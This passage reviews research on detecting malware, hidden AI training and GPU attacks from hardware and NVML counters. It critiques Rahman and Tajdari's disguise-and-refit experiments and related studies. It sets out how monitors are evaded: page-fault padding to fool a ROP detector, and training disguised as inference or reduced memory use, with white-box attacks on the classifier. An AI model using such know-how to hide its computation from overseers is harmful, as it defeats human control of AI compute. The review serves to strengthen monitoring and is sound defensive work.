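Every study had at least two of them. Zhou and colleagues point out that if every program a detector will check is already known, it doesn't need machine learning, because it could recognise each file by its digital fingerprint. They count Demme and colleagues among those who tested on known programs, but that is accurate only for the malware families with a single variant.

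In their own experiment, they ran 962 malicious and 962 legitimate programs on Windows 7, directly on AMD machines. They ran each program 32 times for one minute, reading six counters 1,000 times a second, and reduced each recording to 12 numbers. They then compared splitting the data by recording, which allowed runs of the same program to fall on both sides of the split, as in earlier work, with splitting it by program, which kept all 32 runs together.

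They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

They reported one split of each type, and then averages over 1,000 rounds of tenfold cross-validation. In each round, they shuffled the data, divided it into ten parts and used each part once as the test. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

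| Classifier | One split, by recording | One split, by program | Average, by recording | Average, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Decision tree | 83.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| AdaBoost | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Neural network | 78.8 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 14.3 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

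In the single splits, testing on programs held out of training lowered every score and cut the neural network's by more than half. But the averages across splits barely changed, so the neural network's large drop came from one unusual split. Holding out programs mainly made the results less consistent. For the random forest, three standard deviations grew from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

These averages do not support the claim that leakage explains the good results of earlier studies. Leakage may have mattered little here because the malware came from only 35 families, so the training data probably still included programs from the same families as most of the held-out programs. Holding out whole families would be a harder test.

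The stronger objection is that a score of about 80% is too low for practical use. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a detector with a false discovery rate of 20% would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 executable files in a standard Windows 7 installation. This is a mistake, because the false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong. The calculation needs the false-positive rate, which follows from their other figures. In the single split by program, the random forest had a precision of 84.4% and a detection rate of 78.4%. With equal numbers of malicious and legitimate recordings, this gives:

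false-positive rate = 0.784 × (1 − 0.844) ÷ 0.844 = 14.5%

If the Windows files behaved like the legitimate programs in the test, the detector would flag about 192 of them. That is fewer than 264 but still far too many for an antivirus program that deletes what it flags. It might be tolerable for a first filter, one of the uses Demme and colleagues suggested, because slower, more thorough software would then examine the flagged programs.

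Zhou and colleagues also doubt that counters can distinguish malicious from benign behaviour even in principle. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but a user may encrypt the same files for privacy, and the processor does the same work in both cases. To illustrate this, they modified the text editor Notepad++ to include ransomware that encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers missed it completely. The sixth had a precision of 51%, so it could hardly tell the altered editor from the original.

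This is a good argument against detecting malice in general, but it is weaker against a detector for a particular kind of computation. Demme and colleagues mostly tried to recognise new variants of known malware families. Similarly, a monitor for undeclared AI training would only need to detect whether the GPU was training a model, not infer the operator's intentions. The Notepad++ result is still relevant to such a monitor, because the readings from a larger permitted job can hide a small amount of unwanted work.

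Zhou and colleagues also ran two benchmark programs inside and outside a virtual machine on the same computer and compared the counter readings. For most events, the readings inside the virtual machine correlated poorly with those outside it. A cloud provider would therefore have to test a detector in the same kind of virtual machine that its tenants use.

Zhou and colleagues' own experiment had weaknesses too. They ran one program at a time, so the recordings contained little of a computer's normal background activity. The legitimate programs had internet access and received random key presses and mouse clicks, while the malware had no outside connection. They say this did not affect the readings, but a classifier could have learned to recognise these differences instead of the malware.

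### Counts that change from run to run

A program can produce different counts on two runs with the same input, because the operating system may interrupt it at different moments or place its data in different parts of memory. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) examined 41 security papers that relied on counters. Only four acknowledged this problem, and none corrected for it.

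Das and colleagues measured the errors on three generations of Intel processors, using tiny programs for which they could work out the correct counts by hand. One program used a single repeating instruction to write to memory a million times. The instruction count should have been 1,000,007, but the counter showed 253. The branch count was 246, although the program had no branches.

The instruction count is probably low because the processor counts the whole repetition as one instruction. A detector could allow for that, because the processor would count the same way whenever the program ran. The extra branches are a bigger problem. Das and colleagues traced them to page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that the operating system has not yet supplied. Each fault added one to both the instruction and branch counts, and the number of faults depends partly on the state of the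 machine.

Researchers can correct some of these errors. According to Das and colleagues, a study by Weaver and McKee about ten years earlier found that instruction counts varied by about 1% on a standard set of benchmarks, and that adjusting for known causes reduced the variation to less than 0.002%. However, many other events vary between runs even under strict control, and which events are reliable depends on the processor model.

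Errors are larger when programs share a processor. A CPU core switches between programs many times a second, and its counters record whatever is running. To measure one program, the monitor must save the counts when that program stops and restore them when it resumes. Das and colleagues found that several earlier studies, including the one by Demme and colleagues, only checked which program was running when they took a reading. Their readings could therefore include counts from other programs and miss some of the target program's own.

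To measure the effect, they recorded malware and five ordinary applications while video streams kept the processor more than 60% busy. One malware sample stopped and resumed 11,735 times in a minute, which could have corrupted about 15% of its windows. Saving the counts properly raised the average F1 for separating malware from legitimate programs only from 87% to 89%. The gain was much larger when the classifier had to name the malware family. For the delf family, a decision tree's F1 rose from 62% to 94%.

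These scores are probably too high, because Das and colleagues appear to have split their data by window, so windows from the same run could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The comparison between the two recording methods is more informative, because this flaw affected both sets of scores. Even with the better method, the classifiers confused Internet Explorer with malware often enough for Das and colleagues to advise against relying on counters alone to detect malware.

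### When the attacker responds

Das and colleagues also showed that an attacker could exploit counting errors. They tested a published detector for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together short fragments of code already in a computer's memory. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, whose destination the processor usually mispredicts. The detector raised an alarm if six mispredicted returns occurred within 18 instructions.

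It was already a poor detector. In 60 runs of real attacks, it gave 79 correct alerts and 2,019 false ones. Das and colleagues then worked out how to evade it:

1. The attacker reserves a block of memory but does not use it.
2. Between the original fragments, the attacker inserts new ones that touch this memory and cause page faults.
3. Each page fault adds one to the instruction count, so the count for six returns rises above the detector's limit.

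About 20 extra counts would be enough, and their modified attack produced thousands.

Reading the counters more often made detection worse. In a separate test with a tighter limit, the detection rate was 19% when the processor paused for a reading after every six mispredicted returns, and zero when it paused after every one. Each pause added to the instruction count, which helped hide the attack.

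Attackers can evade detection even when the counters are accurate. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which an attacker probes a detector to learn how it behaves, then adds harmless instructions to the malware until the detector no longer flags it. Neural networks were harder to evade than simpler classifiers, but attackers could evade them too. The researchers defended against this by switching at random between several different detectors. An attacker who knew exactly how all the detectors worked could still evade them, but this became harder as the number of detectors rose.

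### Later work

*A Cautionary Tale* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a shorter restatement of their earlier paper, says that many researchers have since avoided the faults they identified. Not everyone has. The study by Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues, first published in 2024, cites the 2018 re-test and describes its more realistic split. Yet its own method section describes splitting 7,400 records into 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, and doesn't mention any attempt to keep the programs in the two sets separate.

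Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues mainly studied how few counters a detector needs. One neural network's accuracy fell from 82% with 16 counters to 77% with two, but possible leakage makes both figures hard to interpret. The researchers leave attacks on the detector to future work. *Silent Blindness*, an October 2026 paper on the hardware itself, is about how vulnerable such detectors are to faults.

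Together, these studies suggest four requirements for testing any detector based on counters. Whole programs must be absent from the fitting data, other work must run in the background, the results must hold over repeated runs and splits, and somebody must try to evade the finished detector. None of the three main studies met all four in its malware experiments:

| Study | Programs held out | Background work | Repetition | Attempts to evade |
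|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demme and colleagues | only in families with several variants | normal system activity, three users | separate runs for fitting and testing | none |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | little, one program at a time | 32 runs per program, 1,000 rounds of cross-validation | ransomware hidden in a text editor |
| Das and colleagues | apparently not | processor more than 60% busy | tenfold cross-validation | none against the malware detector |

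The ransomware test was also fairly mild, because Zhou and colleagues did not tune the program to the classifiers. An attacker could keep adjusting the disguise until it worked, and an operator hiding AI training could do the same with a copy of the monitor's software.

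## Experiments on recognising hidden training from GPU counters

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published an experiment on detecting an opponent who keeps changing the disguise, a problem that the malware studies mostly left out. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. Over five rounds, they tried to fool their own classifier with disguised training jobs and refitted it on the results.

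### The recordings

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192 GB. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours, or five minutes of GPU time per run.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | image classifiers, GPT-2, language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, LoRA |
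| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | chat models up to the size of DeepSeek-V3, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | scientific computing, mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

Inference means running a finished model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of training that updates a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

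The number of distinct workloads is less certain. The paper gives a total of 162, but its separate counts add up to 149 in one place and 152 in another. Each workload appears about nine times on average, whichever total is used.

During each run, a program read nine NVML values once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, the processor and memory clocks, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

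### From readings to a verdict

Of the 166 statistics that the software computes for each window, 117 are basic ones, such as the average, the spread and the highest value of each reading. The rest describe how the readings change over time or relate to one another. Four kinds matter most for the argument that follows:

- **Mean power** is the average over the window, which separates a busy GPU from an idle one.
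- **Periodicity** measures whether a pattern repeats. The software compares the power record with a copy of itself shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and does the same for utilisation and memory. If power rises and falls every ten seconds, the copy shifted by ten seconds will closely match the original, while the copy shifted by five seconds will be nearly its opposite.
- **Power–memory correlation** measures how closely power and memory readings rise and fall together.
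- **Cumulative energy** is the sum of the power readings over time. Thirty one-second readings that average 600 W add up to 18,000 joules.

Two of these are less informative than they sound. Over a fixed window, cumulative energy is mean power multiplied by the window's length, so it adds information only if it is summed over a longer period. The paper doesn't specify the period. The software also searches the power record for the rhythm of epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. A 30-second window can show a repeating epoch only if each one lasts about 15 seconds or less. That is possible for a small image classifier, but an epoch takes far longer for a large language model.

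Rahman and Tajdari tried four types of classifier on these statistics. A random forest of 400 decision trees did best, with 98.2% accuracy, and another method based on decision trees was within 0.1 percentage points of that. Logistic regression, which multiplies each statistic by a weight and adds up the results, reached only 89.8%. The gap suggests that much of the useful information is in combinations of statistics, such as variable power together with rising memory use.

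### Results on familiar and unfamiliar work

How hard a test is depends on what the classifier has already encountered, as in the malware studies. Rahman and Tajdari divided their recordings in several ways:

| New to the classifier | Work in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The run | nearly all of the recordings, disguises included | 98.2% |
| The run | undisguised work | 100% |
| The workload | undisguised work | 97.6% |
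| The GPU model | apparently undisguised work | 99.4% to 100% |

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group in turn, keeping all the windows from a run in the same group. This test produced the paper's main result, the 98.2%, along with the detection rate of 98.9% and the false-positive rate of 3.06%. The test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones, although the paper introduces it as a baseline without disguises. The 98.2% therefore mixes ordinary work with disguises that were usually also present in the runs used to train the classifier. Of the windows the classifier flagged, 97.4% were training workloads, but more than half of all the windows in the test were training workloads, which would not be true of most fleets that a regulator wanted to check.

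Splitting by run still allows other runs of the same workload into the fitting data. A harder test withheld whole workloads, and accuracy on undisguised work fell from 100% to 97.6%. This small drop is good evidence that the classifier was not just recognising particular jobs. The test was still fairly easy, because many workloads closely resembled others in the collection. For example, the language models included Qwen-2.5 in sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so withholding one size would probably leave others in the fitting data.

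Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each of the nine GPU models after fitting it to the other eight. It made no errors on eight of them. On the B200, it scored 99.4% in the paper's text and 99.8% in its table. This result is useful to a regulator, who could not record every workload on every new chip. But the collection included two versions of the A100 and three closely related Hopper chips, so for most of the data-centre GPUs, the fitting data included a very similar model.

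Classifiers fitted to a single GPU model worked less well. One fitted to a data-centre model was consistently more than 90% accurate on another data-centre model, but one fitted to a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than chance. This is probably because the basic readings have such different ranges. A classifier fitted to the 6 GB laptop chip has no examples of a job that uses 60 GB, and its decision trees treat all values above their highest threshold alike. Rahman and Tajdari consider this failure irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could collect recordings from many GPU models. That is reasonable for Nvidia's chips, but they tested no others, and AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs may differ from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at least as much as a laptop chip does.

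Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. A five-second window holds only five readings, too few to show a slow rhythm or to compare with a copy shifted by ten seconds. Most of the classifier's success on this collection therefore probably came from the levels of the readings and their short-term variation. The paper attributes more of it to patterns over time, based on its analysis of operations per byte.

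### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier and measured how often it detected them. They then refitted it with recordings of the new disguises and sometimes added new statistics. In the fifth round, the evader could inspect the classifier's internal workings (white-box access).

The table gives the detection rate for each kind of disguise using four versions of the classifier: one fitted only to undisguised work, the one from the previous round, one refitted with examples of that disguise, and one refitted with examples of other disguises only.

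| Round and kind of disguise | Undisguised work only | Previous round's | Refitted, disguise seen | Refitted, disguise unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered utilisation | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2. Reduced memory use, imitation of other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3. Training made to resemble inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined methods, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
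| 4. Work spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5. White-box | – | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads was a poor defence and missed one of the second-round disguises every time. Retraining it on examples of the disguises raised detection to 100%, but that figure applies only to evaders who reuse a method included in the training data.

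The tests that withheld one family at a time are a better guide to practical use. The average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families that did not use white-box access and 92.2% for all 20. These averages count each family equally, whether it had one variant or eleven. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for unseen strategies as 98.2%, but that figure is the accuracy across the whole collection.

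The detection rate was below 90% for five families. Two were white-box disguises (87.4% and 42.6%), one made training resemble inference (87.3%), and two altered utilisation (80.4% and 59.1%). The family at 59.1% dates from the first round, so an evader could avoid the classifier fairly often without inside knowledge of it.

The defender had some knowledge of even the unseen disguises. When one family of disguises was withheld, closely related families stayed in the fitting data. The researchers had also studied every disguise before settling on their statistics, so withholding a disguise's recordings did not remove what they had learned from it. They added power–memory correlation and cumulative energy in response to the third round, and measures of how quickly memory use levels off in response to a disguise in the fifth. A disguise that nobody on the monitoring side has thought of could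 therefore evade detection better than these averages imply.

A real evader would also aim at the classifier currently in use. The results for the previous round's classifier are closest to that situation, and they are much worse. About half of the third-round disguises got through, and the lowest detection rates were 20% in the second round and 6% in the fifth. The defender recovered each time because it received correctly labelled recordings of the new disguise. A regulator would have to get those recordings by catching an evader or by employing people to invent the disguises first.

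However, a monitor would have many chances to catch a long training run, and the published rates appear to be for single windows. Suppose the classifier flagged 43% of the windows from a disguised run and 3% of those from a GPU with no hidden training. In an hour, or 120 windows, it would raise about 50 alarms for the first and about four for the second, so counting alarms would easily separate them.

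That calculation works only if the errors are spread evenly, and the paper does not report results for whole runs. The 42.6% is an average over three variants. The classifier might have flagged each of them about 43% of the time, or one every time and the other two only 14% of the time. False alarms could also be concentrated in one legitimate workload that the classifier nearly always mistook for training, even if they averaged 3% overall. Counting alarms would then make the mistake look more certain.

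#### White-box disguises

In the last row, 43% and 87% are the classifier's average detection rates for two white-box families, disguised LoRA and disguised training that updated all of a model's weights. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the low rate for LoRA to the few weights it changes and to the large amount of other work mixed in with the training.

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That comparison fits a cloud provider, which can keep its detector secret and change it without notice, better than it fits a treaty. Governments that distrust each other would probably want to inspect any software that could be used to accuse them of cheating, so each would have white-box access from the start. The fifth round is therefore the most relevant part of the experiment for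 a treaty, but it also provides the least evidence, with only two families and one round of refitting. Rahman and Tajdari say more white-box rounds are needed to find out whether a classifier gradually becomes resistant or an evader with access can always beat it.

#### Training on several GPUs

The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, even when Rahman and Tajdari withheld the family being tested. This is the paper's most encouraging result for regulators, because the training runs they worry about need thousands of GPUs.

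Rahman and Tajdari attribute this result to the classifier learning to recognise traffic between GPUs on NVLink. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange weights and gradients (the calculated changes to the weights). But the only traffic measured in the nine readings is PCIe traffic, and the paper later lists NVLink throughput among the counters that a fuller monitor could add. The classifier could at most have picked up side effects of the exchanges, such as changes in power or utilisation. This does not invalidate the detection rates, but nobody has shown what caused them, which makes it harder to predict whether they would hold on a larger cluster.

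### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari believe that the defender has a lasting advantage because training needs more energy than inference. The backward pass makes training take about three times as much computation per token as inference, and more computation uses more energy. An evader can move this energy use to another time or do less training, but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates, which are the purpose of training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the classifier's other features.

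The ratio holds only for equal numbers of tokens, and NVML does not count tokens. Suppose a GPU draws 700 W for an hour, and in that time it can train a model on one million tokens or use the same model to read three million. Either job uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, so the power record would not distinguish them. Data on customer traffic would help only if the monitor could trust it, because an operator hiding a training run could report more traffic.

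The argument also assumes that energy use is proportional to computation. That is plausible for prefill, which uses the chip in a similar way to training, but much less so for decode. When serving a single user, decode fetches all of the model's weights for every token, while a training step fetches them for thousands of tokens at once. Decode can therefore use more energy per token than training, even though it does a third of the arithmetic.

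LoRA also makes the ratio a weaker signal of training. About half of the arithmetic in an ordinary backward pass computes changes to the model's weights. LoRA keeps almost all of the weights fixed and can skip most of that half, so the forward and backward passes together take closer to two times the arithmetic of the forward pass than three. This could explain why LoRA is the hardest kind of training to detect, but Rahman and Tajdari do not test this.

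Rahman and Tajdari report that power was a valuable feature in their own experiments, and they cite POLCA, a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found that inference drew less power than training. POLCA describes normal customer use, so it does not show that an operator would have to stop training to produce power readings like those of inference.

The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for practical use relies surprisingly little on energy. It works in two stages. The first uses all of the statistics to decide whether the GPU is running AI at all. If it is, the second decides between training and inference. For this second stage, they removed the average, highest and lowest values of power, memory and clock speed, to prevent the classifier from memorising the levels typical of particular GPUs and models, and to stop anyone from disguising training as inference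 by matching its levels. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the second stage uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings and does not measure how much energy the GPU uses.

The argument is stronger as a claim about cost. If a disguise left only a tenth of each GPU's time for training, a run that normally took 10,000 GPUs for a month would take 100,000 GPUs for a month, or 10,000 for ten months. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding training in this way is not economically viable at the scale of the largest models, but they did not measure how much their disguises slowed training and leave that to later work. The cost also depends on what the GPUs do when they are not training. Idle GPUs earn nothing, but a company with a large chatbot service could disguise its training with inference it has to run anyway, and that inference could cover its own cost.

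### Profiler counters and Wave

Rahman and Tajdari contrast their method with the one in *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which uses the profiler Nsight Compute. *Wave*, a paper at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS, presents its method as a way to oversee AI models while preserving privacy.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave reads 24 counters for each kernel and identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. They say its results are not directly comparable with theirs because Wave distinguishes between families of inference, while their classifier separates training from everything else.

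The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a different task, checking a model's size while it runs. One test checks that the model is at least as large as its operator claims, which would matter to a customer who paid for a large model and might be getting a small one. Another checks that the model does not exceed a maximum size. In both tests, the program appears to search for a model that would break the rule and still account for the counter readings. If it finds one, it reports a violation.

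The tests in the repository use limits 25% below and 25% above the model's actual size. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the search should find nothing if the operator promised at least 7.5 billion, but it should find a match if the operator promised at least 12.5 billion, because the model is then too small.

The minimum-size test covers several versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, and the repository holds recordings from two consumer GPUs and an H100. Each recording contains only two tokens, one for prefill and one for decode, and the check uses the decode token. The maximum-size test has 14 recordings. In 13 of them, an attacker had restructured the computation to make the model look smaller. The model's layers are 1,024 numbers wide, far narrower than those of current large models.

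sept-usc lists no test that sorts inference into families and none that involves training. It is therefore unclear what the 87% to 93% measures, and the figure says little about whether profiler counters would beat NVML at finding hidden training. Wave does have one advantage that a power-based detector lacks. Its checks start from the arithmetic that a model of a given size has to perform, so a violation comes with an explanation that an accused operator could examine.

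Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, which would make a ten-second reply take between 130 and 540 seconds. The repository includes a timing test, but its description gives no results, so these figures rest on their account. They are plausible, given how often Nsight Compute has to repeat a kernel.

A monitor could reduce the average slowdown by profiling occasionally. If it profiled one reply in 1,000, even the largest slowdown would add only about 5% to the total running time. But the slowdown would be obvious during profiling, and an operator who noticed it could run the declared model for that one reply. Occasional profiling is therefore better suited to checking what kind of model is being served than to looking for training that an operator could pause.

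### Scale, missing workloads and honest readings

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one machine, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier training runs connect thousands of machines, and data travels between machines by a different route than it does within one. Rahman and Tajdari expect frontier training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That seems likely for undisguised runs, given the deep power swings that other researchers have measured, but for disguised runs it is an extrapolation from four families on small machines.

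The short runs may also have made the task easier. With five minutes of GPU time per run, a large share of the windows would come from the start, when a job loads its data and fills its memory. Several of the classifier's statistics, such as the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds, describe this period. Someone monitoring a two-month run would nearly always be looking at the middle of it, well after memory use has levelled off.

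The missing workloads are a bigger problem. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is the main work of a commercial chatbot. An operator training in secret would also be most likely to declare this kind of work. The experiment does not show whether the false-positive rate for a busy chatbot would be 3%, or much higher or lower. There is some reason for concern, because the defender responded in the last round partly by collecting more recordings of ordinary inference from language models of matching size. The experiment also left out data processing and predictive analytics.

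The categories of ordinary training do not include reinforcement learning, in which a language model typically generates many answers and then trains on the ones that scored well. Such a job alternates between inference and training, or runs them on separate GPUs, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A regulator would have to decide whether the work of a GPU that only generates answers counts as training, and then test whether the classifier labels it accordingly.

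Rahman and Tajdari wrote all the disguises in PyTorch, a standard software library for building and training models. They did not test disguises that use custom kernels, which give finer control over how the chip works. A government or a leading AI company would have engineers who can write them.

Every result also depends on the readings being correct, and Rahman and Tajdari independently checked only the power readings. They used a smart plug to measure the whole machine's power during 49 of the workloads on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. For undisguised work, each additional watt reported by NVML corresponded to 0.97 W at the wall, on top of about 76 W for the rest of the computer. The typical error was 38 W, so the plug could confirm the general level of power but not small changes.

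The same measurements showed that four of the families of disguise increased the power drawn outside the GPU, which the classifier had no data on. The computer drew 68 to 80 W more than the GPU alone with undisguised AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 W more with these disguises, because they kept the CPU busy. NVML does not measure the CPU, so an inspector would need a meter outside the GPU to detect the increase. In a data centre, the inspector would also have to rule out ordinary reasons for a busy CPU, such as preparing data for the next batch.

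## Experiments on detecting attacks and faults in AI computation

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sorts jobs by type, so it could confirm that a GPU was serving a chatbot without detecting that an intruder had damaged the chatbot or that a faulty connection was slowing it down. Other researchers have looked for such problems in experiments with cryptocurrency miners, attacks on GPU programs, manipulated images and badly configured servers. Their detectors worked best on problems that changed the amount or timing of the machine's work. Attacks and faults that change only the numbers the chip computes are much harder to detect from the same readings.

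### Cryptocurrency miners

*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* explains that each mining algorithm triggers some processor events more than others, and that a miner's repetitive work makes this difference obvious. For example, Bitcoin's algorithm mainly loads the processor, while Monero's mainly loads the memory. There are far fewer algorithms than currencies, so a detector that recognises an algorithm should also detect mining of a new currency that reuses it.

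The researchers tested this on the CPUs of two laptops. They made fifty 30-second recordings of each of 11 mining programs and 11 ordinary tasks, such as video calls and games. Their classifier was almost perfect, even with five-second recordings. However, they tested it on a random tenth of the recordings instead of on programs left out of training, a practice that Zhou and colleagues criticised in malware research.

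Tanana describes two studies from 2023 that extended this work to GPUs. In the first, Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth found that CPU counters could reveal a miner running on the CPU but not one on the GPU. They added the GPU's fan speed, temperature, power, utilisation and memory utilisation, and detected 99.86% of GPU miners. Tanana doubts that all five readings are useful, because temperature and fan speed are closely linked and temperature also depends on the room, the card and the thermal paste.

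*MagTracer* used a magnetic sensor outside the GPU to detect cryptocurrency mining. Mining drew currents of up to 30 amps, which produced a strong magnetic field near the card. The sensor detected more than 98% of mining on 14 GPU models, with a false-positive rate below 0.7%. A remote intruder cannot tamper with such a sensor, but the owner has to install one in every machine.

Tanana used ordinary mining software in his experiments instead of real malware, because he could not isolate malware in a virtual machine without slowing the GPU too much. He also says it is unclear whether his method could find a miner that shares a GPU with a game or an AI training job. This is a serious gap for AI data centres. His miners filled at least 96% of the GPU's memory, which would be impossible on a GPU that already held a large language model. An intruder there would have to use a smaller miner or wait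 for an idle GPU, and the readings would differ in each case.

### Six workloads on one type of GPU

Benda and colleagues compared miners with other attacks. They took 20 readings through NVML ten times a second, for five minutes per workload, on Nvidia L40S GPUs:

| Workload | Utilisation | Power | Processor clock | Outgoing PCIe traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 45 W | 0 to 1,755 MHz | not given |
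| Simulated training | 99.7% | 349 W | 1,478 MHz | not given |
| Simulated inference | 0% | below 90 W | 2,520 MHz | 627 KB/s |
| Simulated miner | 0% | 87 W | 2,422 MHz | 41 KB/s |
| Copying data out of the GPU | 0% | 34 W | 210 MHz | 603 KB/s |
| RowHammer | 100% | 237 W | 2,520 MHz | 752 KB/s |

Benda and colleagues conclude that the readings together separate all six workloads. That is true of these recordings, but they did not build a classifier or measure a false-positive rate, and they appear to have recorded each workload only once. Some of the differences between workloads could therefore come from the cards or the conditions. For instance, the GPU that was copying data stayed at 25°C, about five degrees cooler than the idle one. A working GPU should not be cooler than an idle one, so the two recordings probably came from different cards or were made at different room temperatures.

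Two of the simulated attacks may not have run as intended. The miner reused the training job's matrix multiplication but drew only a quarter of the power. Benda and colleagues attribute this to how the miner scheduled its work. A simpler explanation is that the miner reserved the GPU, which raised the clock speed, but did almost no computing.

The copying program has a similar problem. Benda and colleagues label it a denial-of-service attack, although it imitates the theft of a model's weights by repeatedly copying one gigabyte to the host machine. At the 603 KB/s that NVML reported, a single copy would take about 28 minutes, much longer than the recording. Either NVML misreported the traffic, which would make this reading useless for detecting theft, or the program copied very little, which would mean that the recording contains hardly any simulated theft.

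The RowHammer recording is more convincing. The attack works because memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. If a program does this often enough before the chip refreshes the charges, it can flip bits, including ones that belong to another program.

The GPU drew less power during the attack than during the training job because its arithmetic units were mostly waiting for memory. They also mostly wait for memory in many legitimate programs, including a chatbot in the decode phase. Benda and colleagues' inference job was a tiny two-layer network that paused for 40 ms between batches, so their experiment does not show whether a monitor could distinguish RowHammer from a busy chatbot.

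Sharing a GPU would make detection harder still. In earlier runs, Benda and colleagues recorded 99% utilisation on GPUs they thought were idle, because other users' jobs were running on them. They then reserved each GPU for their own use, which a cloud provider that rents out shared GPUs cannot do.

### Checking programs against a trusted recording

An owner who knows exactly which program should be running can run a more precise test by comparing a new recording of the program with an earlier, trusted one, which hardware engineers call a golden model. The method works well on simple processors, which repeat a program in nearly the same way each time. On a GPU, thousands of threads run at once in an order that changes from run to run, so small delays add up and a long recording soon no longer lines up in time with the original.

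Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, propose dividing the reference into short pieces, usually one per kernel, and checking each piece separately:

1. The owner adds a tiny marker program before and after each kernel. The marker performs an unusual memory operation called an atomic compare-and-swap, which makes one of the GPU's counters jump. It can also signal the kernel's settings, such as the size of its input.
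2. The owner runs the whole program in secure conditions and records how many instructions each kernel executes and how often it reads and writes memory.
3. When the program is in use, the monitor records the same counters, cuts the recording at the markers and selects the matching reference for each kernel.
4. The monitor shifts the two recordings to find their best alignment and calculates how closely they correlate. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and four mismatches in a row trigger an alarm.

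Almusaddar and colleagues tested four attacks. For each program, they made 100 reference recordings, 100 more normal recordings and 100 during an attack. These are the average results:

| Attack | What the attacker does | GPU | Programs tested | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | writes past the end of a memory area to make the kernel run the attacker's code | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% |
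| Mind control | makes a neural network skip one of its layers | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% |
| RowHammer | accesses the same part of memory thousands of times | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowdown | abuses the memory's protection against RowHammer to make other programs wait | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% |

Mind control is the clearest example of tampering that changes the amount of work. It can reduce an image classifier to guessing, and the owner might notice only that its answers had become bad. The attack is visible in the counters because one kernel is missing. CifarNet, a small image classifier, normally shows eight bursts of activity between the markers, and the second burst disappeared when the attacker skipped the corresponding layer.

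The rates varied widely between programs. For a sorting program, the monitor detected 87% of buffer overflows, with a false-positive rate of 25%. The program's kernels finished so quickly that the monitor took fewer than 20 readings of each one. False alarms matter more here than in most of the other studies because Almusaddar and colleagues intend the system to stop any program that fails the check. If the 2% rate for neural networks applied to every run, a model that ran 1,000 times a day would be wrongly stopped 20 times a day.

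The attackers in these tests also did not try to hide. An attacker could replace a layer with a kernel that did the same amount of work on meaningless numbers, instead of skipping the layer. The instruction and memory counts might then match the reference, even though the model's answers would be just as bad.

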